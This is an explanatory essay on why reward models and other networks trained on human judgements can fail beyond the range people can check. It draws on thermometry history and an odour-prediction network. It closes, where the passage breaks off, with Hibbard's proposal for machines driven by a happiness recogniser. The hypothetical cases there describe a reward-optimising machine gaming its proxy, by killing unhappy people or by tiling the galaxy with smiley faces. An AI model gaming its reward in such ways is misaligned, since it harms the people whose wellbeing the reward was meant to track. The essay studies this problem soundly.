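# Why networks trained to imitate human judgement can fail where humans cannot check

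## What imitating human judgement means, and where checking ends

In machine learning, imitating human judgement means collecting people's judgements on a set of cases and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match them. Developers use this method for questions that nobody can write down a rule to answer, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary is fair. They also use it for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. It tends to work where people judge well. Many alignment proposals also rely on the network in cases that people cannot judge, and it is much less obvious that this works.

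### How a network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a case, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs one or more numbers. To train it, developers collect examples, each pairing a case with a label, the output they want for that case. They also choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. A common loss is the average of the squared differences. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

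The training examples come from a particular source, such as certain cameras, kinds of question or years. The training distribution is how often that source produces each kind of case. Developers normally hold back some examples from the same source and test the finished network on them. A good score is decent evidence that the network handles new cases of a familiar kind, but weak evidence about cases the source would hardly ever produce. Using the network on those cases is called extrapolation.

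### Reward models and RLHF

The best-known use of imitated judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT popularised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they have the language model write new responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

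The reward model gives each response a single number, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A is preferred 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 73% when its score is 1 higher, and about 95% when its score is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

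In the last step developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One reason is that the comparisons cover responses from earlier models, while the model in training soon writes different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap. The gap can be large enough to ruin a training run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. Its developers also kept mathematics out of this stage, because a program can check a mathematical answer more reliably than a reward model can score it. In an early experiment, including mathematics lowered the score on a competition exam by 2%.

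Training is now commonly divided between programmatic checks and human preferences. Lambert treats training against programmatic checks as a separate stage alongside RLHF, so human preferences matter most where no such check exists. Mistakes in those preferences are also hardest to notice there.

### Imitation error and report error

Three quantities need to be kept apart. For a case x, let y(x) be the target quantity, the thing people actually want to know. Let h(x) be the human report, what people typically say about y(x) after examining the case. Let f(x) be the output of the imitator, the network trained to reproduce such reports. Then

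f(x) − y(x) = [f(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − y(x)].

The equation subtracts h and adds it back. The first bracket is the imitation error and the second is the report error. The checkable range is the set of cases where the report error is reliably small.

Suppose a photograph shows a crowd of 5,000. People who glance at it typically say 3,000, and a network trained on such guesses outputs 3,100. The imitation error is +100 and the report error is −2,000, so the network's total error is −1,900. A developer who tests the network against more human guesses will see only the imitation error of +100.

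The two errors need different fixes. More labels, a larger network or longer training can bring the network's estimate of 3,100 closer to the 3,000 that people report. To get closer to the true count of 5,000, the developer has to change the reports, either by giving people a grid to count with or an hour instead of a glance, or by using turnstile counts instead.

Individual reports scatter, and a network trained on squared error settles near their average, so random errors cancel out. That is why h(x) here stands for the typical report. A mistake that most people share remains in the average, and collecting another million reports of the same kind only estimates that average, mistake included, more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters who work under strain. If strain pushes their judgements in random directions,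 the effect averages out as the dataset grows, but if it keeps pushing them the same way, the effect survives aggregation and can enter the reward model. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, though the statistics behind it are not in doubt.

A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) is consistent with this. The researchers trained networks to predict ratings and replaced some of the simulated raters with faulty ones. With 30% of the raters adding random noise, the networks still accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. Raters who consistently marked too high or too low, or who compressed their marks into a narrow range, did more damage. With 50% of the raters faulty in these ways, the networks accounted for less than 40% of the variation.

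Experts have report errors too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians between pairs of AI answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The most preferred model received failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the third most preferred. Not every model faced the same cases, so these figures don't rank the models fairly. More importantly, surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the safety ratings did. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would have no imitation error, but would still reward length and clarity about as much as safety.

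### When departing from the report helps

In the crowd example, the network's imitation error made its estimate more accurate, since 3,100 is closer to 5,000 than 3,000 is. In general, f is more accurate than h whenever it differs from h in the direction of y, unless it overshoots y by at least the size of h's error. So a low imitation error has little value in itself, and people who argue that imitators can surpass their sources have a point.

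Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to predict the next move in chess games between people rated no higher than 1000. When the network nearly always played the move it predicted as most likely, it reached a rating of around 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, and the most likely move works as a majority vote among them. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, and the researchers link such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

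Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest, and the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They acknowledge that real non-experts tend to share their misconceptions. Voting moves the network from one person's answer to the most common answer, so it doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. They also describe how a network can do better than voting by combining facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. To do this, the network needs some way of generalising that the labels alone don't supply.

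### What the training data leave open

Suppose that every training example lies inside the checkable range, where reports and truth agree. A network that computes h everywhere then has zero loss, and so does a network that computes y everywhere. So does any other function that agrees with them on the examples and does something bizarre elsewhere. The loss depends only on the examples, so it cannot favour one of these functions over another. (Adding examples from outside the range would break the tie, but the labels there are human reports, so it would break it in favour of h.)

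Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with two functions, x² and 4^(x−1). Both perfectly fit two data points, one with label 1 at x = 1 and the other with label 4 at x = 2.

| x | x² | 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 256 |
| 10 | 100 | 262,144 |

More points between 1 and 2 help less than expected, because the curves never differ by more than about 0.26 there and real labels are noisy. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on any method that uses only data from inside the range. If two functions differ by a typical amount ε there, and n examples carry noise of size σ, then for at least one of the two functions, the method's chance of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the limit is about 60% for a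 hundred examples, barely better than guessing, and 99% for ten thousand. But if the functions agree exactly inside the range, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any number of examples. The limit also applies to testing on held-out examples, because they come from the same range.

Training still produces one function among the many that fit the data, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one. This bias comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training algorithm, the form of the inputs, and any earlier training. Aguilar and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks on the curve sin(x) between −π and π. The first received x itself, while the second received sin x and cos x, which builds in the assumption that the pattern repeats. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, but between π and 3π the first was off by 155.9% and the second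 by 0.3%. The second network succeeded because the researchers had given it the right assumption. If the true curve had been the polynomial that closely matches sin(x) over the training range, the second network's error would have been 99.8%.

Reward models have their own inductive biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons. Even the random seed used in pretraining matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data.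 When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses on summarising or helpfulness tasks, they disagreed more than half the time.

Models can also disagree in this way when both have good test scores. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) fitted two models that infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. Their average errors on later data were similar, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Neither model's average error would have revealed this, because it is measured only against the labels and not against the other model's readings.

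### How networks extrapolate

Researchers have some results on how networks behave beyond their training data, but no general theory. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small networks on simple curves and found that standard networks extend the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. Adding a single layer norm, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, made the outputs level off instead. The paper also proves that the outputs of infinitely wide networks with a layer norm stay bounded however far the input goes.

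With complicated inputs such as images and text, another common pattern is for outputs to drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this across eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant is close to the best single guess someone could make without seeing the input. If the network was trained on ratings with squared error, that guess is the average rating. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

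A straight line, a plateau and an average have no particular connection to either the truth or human reports, so outside the training distribution the imitation error can return on top of the report error. The output may give no warning of this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network performs the same operation on strange inputs as on ordinary ones and answers just as fluently.

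Large pretrained models can use what they learned from earlier data. In the sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues also tried TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other series. It continued the wave with an error of only 8.9%, without being told that the pattern repeats. But it continued the polynomial data as a wave too, with an error of 99.8%. Its earlier training had biased it towards waves, which helps when the data really are waves. Much of the hope that imitators will work where humans can't check them depends on pretraining supplying the right bias in this way.

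### Three ways in which checking ends

The training distribution and the range of cases people can check have different boundaries. If people could judge a case correctly but haven't been asked to, the developer can collect more labels. Outside the range people can check, collecting more labels no longer works, for reasons that vary from case to case.

Human senses sometimes saturate. Above a certain brightness, everything looks dazzling. Reports of how hot things feel have a similar upper limit, beyond which they stay the same while the temperature keeps changing, and a network trained on those reports inherits the limit. People often know when a sense has saturated, and an instrument with a wider range solves the problem.

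Sometimes the judge sees only part of the situation. For example, a person who rates a summary without reading the original cannot tell an accurate sentence from a plausible invented one. When two cases look identical to the judge but have different values of y, no amount of skill or effort would let the judge report y correctly for both. The judge may also feel no doubt. The remedy is to show the judge more of the situation, but this requires knowing which part is missing.

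An imitator may receive inputs that the judge never saw, such as the original document. It could then learn to report either what the judge would believe or what is true, and both score equally well on cases the judge can check. Among networks that answer questions about what a model represents, researchers call the first kind a human simulator and the second a direct translator.

Sometimes the judge has all the relevant information but not enough time or skill to assess it. A bug in a long computer program is there in the code, but a reviewer with ten minutes may still miss it. The report error in such cases depends on the time, skill and tools available, so a second day, a specialist or a good tool can make a case checkable. That makes this limit the easiest of the three to extend, at least until the amount of work grows faster than the help available.

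## Networks trained on human reports of heat and smell

People can describe how hot something feels and how it smells, but only heat has a good measuring instrument, the thermometer. Comparing a thermometer with a network trained on people's reports of heat shows what the network lacks. For smell, people's descriptions are the best data available, and a network trained on them does about as well as a trained person.

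### Copying reports of hotness

In a thought experiment from alignment research, people touch many objects and report how hot each one feels, and developers train a network to reproduce the reports. The network would save people from touching things, but it would be worth far less to science than a thermometer. (The thought experiment is a criticism of plans to train networks on researchers' explanations of other networks.)

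A thermometer gives a single number, which anyone can compare with other readings. More importantly, we can use that number to predict what happens when things touch. If a block at 80 °C touches a block at 20 °C, the hotter one cools and the colder one warms until they reach the same temperature. This is true of copper, water and bread.

Developers can easily get people to rate how hot an object feels from 0 to 100, but it is harder to get ratings that predict heat flow. A metal railing and a wooden bench that have stood outside overnight have the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Someone relying on touch would expect the bench to warm the railing if they were in contact, but it wouldn't. A network that reproduced people's reports perfectly would make the same mistake. So even at ordinary temperatures, people can reliably compare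 the temperatures of objects by touch only if the objects are made of similar materials.

On this view, the valuable part of inventing the thermometer was discovering that one number per object predicts which way heat will flow, and training a network to predict people's reports skips that step. The training does seem to reward matching the reports rather than making the discovery, but that doesn't rule out a network making it anyway. How hot something feels depends on its temperature and its material, so a network trained on enough materials might compute the temperature as a step towards predicting the report. It would still output only the report, so developers would have to find the temperature inside the network.

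### An example at 500 °C

Suppose people rate how hot objects feel, and the objects are all made of the same metal. From 5 to 50 °C their rating is twice the temperature, and everything hotter gets 100. Real ratings would be less regular, but the exact figures don't matter. The network's input is the reading of an infrared sensor, which keeps rising with temperature far beyond what a hand could bear. The following three networks all fit every rating between 5 and 50 °C perfectly.

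| Temperature | Human report | Steep network | Shallow network | Flat network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 °C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 °C | 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
| 1,500 °C | 100 | 3,000 | 1,550 | 100 |

Above 50 °C, the steep network keeps adding two points per degree, the shallow network adds one, and the flat network adds none. The steep and shallow networks differ by 450 points at 500 °C, and ratings from the training range cannot show which is right.

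The flat network predicts the human report at 500 °C perfectly, but it gives the same output at 1,500 °C, so it can't rank furnaces at those two temperatures. The steep and shallow networks rank them correctly, even though their imitation errors at 500 °C are 900 and 450 points. A developer who judged the networks by how well they matched people would pick the flat one, the only one that can't rank the furnaces. Collecting ratings at 500 °C and training on them would flatten the other two networks as well, because every new label would be 100.

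One way to check the networks at 500 °C is to drop a 100-gram iron block from the furnace into a litre of water at 20 °C. If no steam escapes and iron takes the same amount of heat to warm by a degree at every temperature, a block at 500 °C warms the water to about 25 °C and a block at 1,500 °C warms it to about 36 °C. People can feel that difference, so the experiment lets them compare temperatures they can't judge directly, but it relies on an assumption about iron. Scientists who extended the temperature scale repeatedly made assumptions of this kind.

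### How thermometers outgrew their tested range

A mercury thermometer also has a limited range, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C and boils at about 357 °C. It isn't always obvious when the thermometer has stopped working. Johann Gmelin, who praised the thermometer as "not subject to the same deception as the senses", recorded −120 °F (−84 °C) on an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743 after the mercury had frozen, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

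Chang's book is about how people could come to trust thermometers when they had no reliable ones to check them against. Even the fixed points used for calibration were unreliable. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that in 1776 the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then didn't boil until it reached 112.2 °C. Scientists eventually settled on the temperature of steam at standard pressure, which is much more stable. They had to learn which conditions made the reference reliable before they could calibrate anything with it.

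Mercury and alcohol thermometers can agree at reliable fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and still disagree in between. You couldn't find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This gave people a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though, as Granados Mateo points out, it didn't prove that they were correct.

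Agreement between different kinds of thermometer is better evidence. At Fort Albany in 1781–82, Thomas Hutchins used an experiment designed by Henry Cavendish to measure the freezing point of mercury and got −40 °C, but the method relied on the unproven assumption that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the same point with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that, NYU reports. Alcohol and a metal junction have little in common, so they would be unlikely to err by the same amount. However, the modern figure is −38.8 °C, so all of these instruments were more than a degree off.

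### Wedgwood's clay pyrometer

Extending the scale upwards went much worse at first. Kilns are far hotter than boiling mercury, and potters judged their heat by the colour of the glow. Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* recounts how the English potter Josiah Wedgwood complained that terms such as red heat and white heat were "indeterminate expressions". He wanted to replace human reports with an instrument.

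Clay shrinks in the kiln and stays shrunk when it cools. Wedgwood therefore moulded pieces of clay to a standard size, fired them, and slid them along a narrowing groove in a brass gauge. A piece from a hotter kiln was smaller and went further before it stuck. A scale along the groove gave the result in degrees Wedgwood, as Embleton (2023) describes in *Degrees Wedgwood*.

The clay scale began at red heat, where mercury thermometers had already failed, so nothing connected the two. In 1784 Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, used a piece of silver as a bridge. Silver expands with heat, and he could measure the expansion both at temperatures that mercury could handle and at temperatures that shrank clay. His calculation had four steps:

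1. Between 50 °F and the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, the silver moved 27.5 divisions on its own gauge. Each division was therefore worth 20 °F.
2. In a hot oven, the silver reached 66 divisions and the clay read 2¼ degrees. That put the oven at 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370 °F.
3. In a hotter oven, the silver reached 92 divisions and the clay read 6¼ degrees. That put the oven at 50 + 92 × 20 = 1,890 °F.
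4. Four degrees of clay had covered 520 °F, so each was worth 130 °F, and the zero of the clay scale was at about 1,077 °F.

Cast iron melted at 130 on the clay scale. Wedgwood therefore put its melting point at 17,977 °F, or almost 10,000 °C, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. The modern value is between 2,100 and 2,190 °F.

Wedgwood repeated the comparison several times, got nearly the same results, and wrote that he had "little apprehension of any material error". But every repetition assumed that silver keeps expanding evenly beyond the boiling point of mercury and that clay keeps shrinking evenly as it gets hotter. Repeating the experiment could reduce random errors but could not correct an error in either assumption. He had also measured an interval of only four clay degrees, then extrapolated in a straight line about 31 times that distance beyond it.

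In 1830 the chemist Daniell reviewed the attempts to correct Wedgwood's clay temperature scale in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids*. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau had compared the clay's shrinkage with the expansion of platinum and cut the value of a clay degree from 130 °F to 62.5 °F. But his comparison went no higher than the melting point of antimony, well below that of iron. Above that point he assumed, as Wedgwood had, that the clay shrank evenly. His figure for iron's melting point was half of Wedgwood's and still about four times too high.

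Other methods came much closer. Daniell measured the expansion of platinum in furnaces hot enough to melt iron. The French chemists Clément and Desormes took iron that was just about to melt and measured how much ice it could thaw.

| Method | Melting point of cast iron |
|---|---|
| Clay, converted with silver (1784) | 17,977 °F (9,969 °C) |
| Clay, converted with platinum (1811) | 8,696 °F (4,813 °C) |
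| Ice thawed by hot iron | 3,164 °F (1,740 °C) |
| Expansion of platinum, first attempt (1821) | 3,479 °F (1,915 °C) |
| Expansion of platinum, second attempt (1830) | 2,786 °F (1,530 °C) |
| Modern value | 2,100–2,190 °F (1,149–1,199 °C) |

Daniell didn't know about the ice experiments when he made his first measurement. Thawing ice and stretching platinum are very different processes, so the rough agreement between their results was strong evidence against a figure five or six times higher. Chang stresses that no single rival method was better established than the clay, and writes in a passage NYU quotes that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

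However, the agreement was partly misleading. The ice method assumed that iron needs the same amount of heat to warm by a degree at any temperature, and Daniell's first measurement assumed that platinum expands by the same amount for each degree. Both amounts rise with temperature, which pushed both estimates up. Daniell knew about the effect in platinum by 1830, and correcting for it lowered his second figure by about 100 °F. So independent methods can share a mistake, though this one was far smaller than Wedgwood's.

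Chang gives two conditions for extending a measurement into a new range. The new method should agree with the old one wherever both work, and it should fit whatever people already know about the new range. Wedgwood tried to meet these conditions with his silver bridge, but he was still wrong by a factor of eight. Agreement where the ranges overlap was not enough, and he also needed other methods that worked at the melting point of iron and had different weaknesses.

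A test on familiar data checks a network only within the range that data covers. Networks trained on the same reports can't give one another the independent check that methods using ice and platinum gave the clay pyrometer. A hundred networks whose outputs level off at 100 would all output 100 at 500 °C, but their agreement would not be evidence that 100 is correct, because they all learned from the same ratings.

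Wedgwood relied on the clay pieces in his own factory, where he mostly needed to know whether one firing was as hot as another. Daniell calculated that the scale would have fitted the other evidence much better if each clay degree had been worth about 20 °F instead of 130 °F. Like the shallow network, the clay could rank temperatures but gave the wrong numbers.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. On this view, temperature by clay and temperature by mercury are strictly two concepts, and it makes no sense to ask which network is right at 500 °C until someone has chosen a way to measure it. Chang disagrees, because people already had a sense that heat above the boiling point of mercury was more of the same thing, and they expected a new scale to fit this. A potter who knows that one kiln melts iron and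 another melts only silver knows that the first is hotter without using a thermometer. People often have partial knowledge like this where they can't make a full measurement, and it can rule out some of the candidate networks.

### Measurement stability

Žliobaitė proposes a test for trained models that resembles Regnault's test for thermometers. A measurement is stable if all the models that a training procedure could reasonably have produced give about the same reading for the same observation. In symbols, with the details of each model's inputs left out,

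m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for any two such models m₁ and m₂, any observation o, and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The models may use different sensors or process them differently, as long as the readings match. A difference that a fixed conversion removes, such as Celsius against Fahrenheit, doesn't count.

The temperature models from the previous section, whose predictions diverged as the temperature changed, fail this test. Both were simple linear formulas with four inputs. They shared two humidity measures, and each had two gas sensors of its own. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of a set of air-quality records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. The labels were recorded temperatures rather than human judgements, so human error played no part.

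Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree systematically. Suppose the true temperatures are 10, 20 and 30 °C, and one model estimates 11, 20 and 29 while the other estimates 9, 20 and 31. Their average errors are identical, but the first model compresses the scale and the second stretches it. If both continue in a straight line, they will estimate 452 and 548 °C when the true temperature is 500 °C.

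Three standard checks can miss this. Accuracy on new data is the same for both models. Calibration measures whether a model's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. For example, ranges given with 90% confidence should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Two models can both pass this check while erring in opposite directions. A robustness check adds noise to a model's inputs and measures how quickly its error grows, but it doesn't compare the model with another one. In the air-quality experiment, the two models performed similarly on all three checks.

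Žliobaitė recommends training several models, comparing their readings, and accepting slightly lower accuracy for better agreement. One pair of linear models is weak evidence of how often similarly accurate models disagree, and giving them different sensors made disagreement likely. But the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained also had nearly equal accuracy and often chose different responses, so the problem isn't limited to air-quality sensors.

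Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Žliobaitė acknowledges. If people rate everything above 50 °C as 100 and developers include those ratings in the training data, retraining will reliably produce networks that do the same. The test can reveal imitation errors that vary between networks, but not an error in the reports that every network has learned.

### When the feeling is the target

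A common reply to the thermometer argument is that its example is unfair. Temperature is a property of the object, but sometimes people want to know how hot something feels, and asking people is probably the best way to measure that. Human reports are noisy, but instruments are somewhat noisy too, and large groups of people can be quite consistent.

Which network is best depends on the target quantity. If the target is how hot something feels, the typical report is correct almost by definition. The flat network is then exactly right at 500 °C and the steep network is badly wrong, since nobody could feel the difference between 500 °C and 1,500 °C.

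It's hard to say what human reports of heat and smell measure. People presumably combine whatever their senses provide into something useful for the situations they normally face. For example, a railing that feels cold is probably drawing heat from the hand quickly, but the feeling is a poor guide to the railing's temperature. Unless we know which signals people use and what they use them for, it's difficult to predict what they will report in new situations or what will fool them. Training a network on the reports leaves these questions open and adds a second system whose behaviour in new situations is hard to predict.

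So the reply works only when the target is a feeling or an opinion. Readers decide whether they like a summary, but they can be wrong about whether it is accurate. A single quality rating usually mixes the two, and a network trained on such ratings learns the mixture.

The people who built thermometers were also lucky that expansion, melting and heat flow all turned out to depend on a single quantity, so different instruments could give matching readings. Ratings of helpfulness may not depend on any such quantity. If they don't, nobody will be able to build an instrument to measure helpfulness, and people's reports will have to remain the standard.

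### The odour map

Smell is a favourable case for imitating human reports because the target is what people perceive, but it is also a hard one. In some examples from *Hierarchies of smell* (2026), adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms) leaves a molecule's smell unchanged, while in others it removes the smell completely.

In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict how a molecule smells from its structure. They used about 5,000 molecules from two flavour and fragrance databases, and each molecule had several descriptions such as "creamy" or "grassy". The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and outputs a score for each of 138 descriptions. Just before the output, it represents the molecule as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers call this representation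 the principal odor map. Molecules with similar lists tend to smell alike.

When the network was given two molecules held back from the same databases, one that had a particular description and one that didn't, it scored the right one higher about 89% of the time. Because those molecules came from a familiar source, Lee and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They chose 400 new molecules that differed from each other in structure, and from every training molecule in structure or smell. A panel of at least 15 trained people smelled each one twice and rated it on 55 descriptions. To join the panel, people had to rate 20 common smells sensibly and with some consistency.

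The researchers then excluded 77 of the molecules, 42 because they smelled too faint, 32 because of confirmed or possible contamination, and three because they were duplicates or mistakes. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network came closer to the panel's average rating than the median panellist did. An older method, which used a checklist of structural features, did so for 41%. Unlike the panellists, who could smell the samples, the network had only the structure of the molecule named on the label.

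### Why averaging helps

The 53% figure compares the network with one person, and individuals differ a lot in how they perceive smells. A panellist's rating combines what most people smell with that person's own quirks. If the quirks are independent and have a typical size of s, the average of n people is off by about s/√n. For example, if each person is typically off by 15 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 15 people is off by about 4 points. A network that is typically off by 12 points would beat the typical panellist, but its error would still be about three times that of the panel's average.

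If the descriptions come from many people, training averages out their individual quirks, much as it averaged out the blunders of weak chess players.

The experiment couldn't have shown the network doing better than the whole panel, because the panel's average was the standard of comparison. Lee and colleagues note that no instrument reliably measures odour perception. The average was at least repeatable, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two rounds of rating. There is no fact about how something smells beyond how most people perceive it, so most people can't be wrong about a smell in the same way. Averaging therefore works better here than for questions of fact, where it doesn't remove a mistake that most people share.

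### Where the odour map fails

The network did worst on musk, the only description for which it fell outside the range of the human panellists. At least five different kinds of molecule smell musky, so there's no simple structural clue. Garlic and fishy smells were much easier, because garlic smells usually come from molecules that contain sulfur and fishy smells from molecules called amines. The researchers don't expect the network to predict smells well for molecules with structural features missing from its training data.

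Lee and colleagues also built 41 sets of three molecules in which the pair with the most similar structures was not the pair that smelled most alike. The network identified the correct pair in only 50% of the sets, but the older method did so in 19%, which showed that the network had learned more than "similar structure means similar smell".

Other gaps come from what the training data left out. The map doesn't account for concentration, which can change how a substance smells. It predicts the average person's perception rather than any individual's, and it doesn't predict how mixtures smell. *DeepNose* (2024), which describes a different network for predicting smells, notes that databases of this kind often record only whether a word applies, not how strongly.

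Some of the test samples were also contaminated. Lee and colleagues analysed 50 of them with equipment that separates a sample into its components, so that a person can smell each one. They had picked many of these because the panellists disagreed with each other or with the network. The smell came purely from the molecule on the label in only 11 samples. Contaminants caused the smell in 15 and contributed to it in another 20. One sample smelled buttery because it contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. The researchers estimate that about 31.5% of the full set was significantly contaminated.

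The panellists were right that the sample smelled buttery, but the error was in attributing the smell to the molecule on the label. Asking more people would have produced more reports of butter. As with the melting point of iron, the researchers needed a different method to find the mistake.

### Evidence that the map learned more than words

Later research suggests that the network learned more than the vocabulary of its labels. A follow-up study, *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, reports that the map can predict how receptors, brains and behaviour respond to smells in nearly all the land-dwelling species that smell researchers have studied. The training labels contained only human descriptions, so a network that had merely memorised how people use words like "grassy" would be unlikely to predict how other animals respond.

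*Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. The study used 59 substances to compare features from a network trained on human perception with activity in the part of the mouse brain that first processes smells. Eight of the ten main patterns each matched the response to just one chemical class. This surprised the researchers, because nothing in the method required it.

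Different networks also seem to arrive at similar maps. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) reports that the internal representation of DeepNose can predict the principal odor map with a correlation of 0.85. This is encouraging, but both networks learned from words people had attached to molecules, so they could share errors in those words. The animal results are better evidence because they come from a different kind of measurement, which makes them the closest thing in this field to checking a platinum thermometer against ice.

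Lee and colleagues also used the map to place about 500,000 molecules that probably have a smell, most of which nobody has ever made. Rating them all would take about 70 person-years of continuous smelling. For most of these molecules, the network saves people work they could do themselves. Although the molecules are outside the training data, people can check most of the predictions by making the molecule and smelling it.

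### Properties that nobody can smell

However, Lee and colleagues couldn't test halides, which contain elements such as chlorine, or molecules with elements that were new to the network, because they lacked safety data on them. They needed to know whether a molecule was safe before anyone smelled it, and they couldn't learn that from its predicted smell.

Carbon monoxide is the clearest example, since it's poisonous and has no smell. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, lists "odorless" as one of the training descriptions. If a panel reported smelling nothing and a network gave carbon monoxide this label, there would be no report error or imitation error about the smell, but someone who relied on the panel or the network to decide whether the air was safe could still die.

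Some poisonous gases smell, so a network trained on human reports of smell might appear to detect danger in tests that used only those gases. Passing those tests would not show that it could detect carbon monoxide, which has no smell. A larger panel or a more accurate network wouldn't help, because the reports never contained the missing information. A carbon monoxide alarm works because its sensor responds to the gas itself.

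## From a happiness recogniser to reward models: seeking the highest score

The network that predicts smells describes molecules that people have chosen. A reward model's task is harder, because developers train another model to get high scores from it, and it has to judge whatever that model produces. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed controlling super-intelligent machines in much the same way. In the argument that followed, people predicted problems that researchers later measured in reward models.

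### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He doubted that anything like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could control them, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead, he wanted machines that love people.

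Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recogniser into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions. This is close to RLHF, with the recogniser as the reward model.

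Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested adding measures such as health and wealth.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected by email in 2006. Yudkowsky set out the argument in full in *Magical Categories* (2008).

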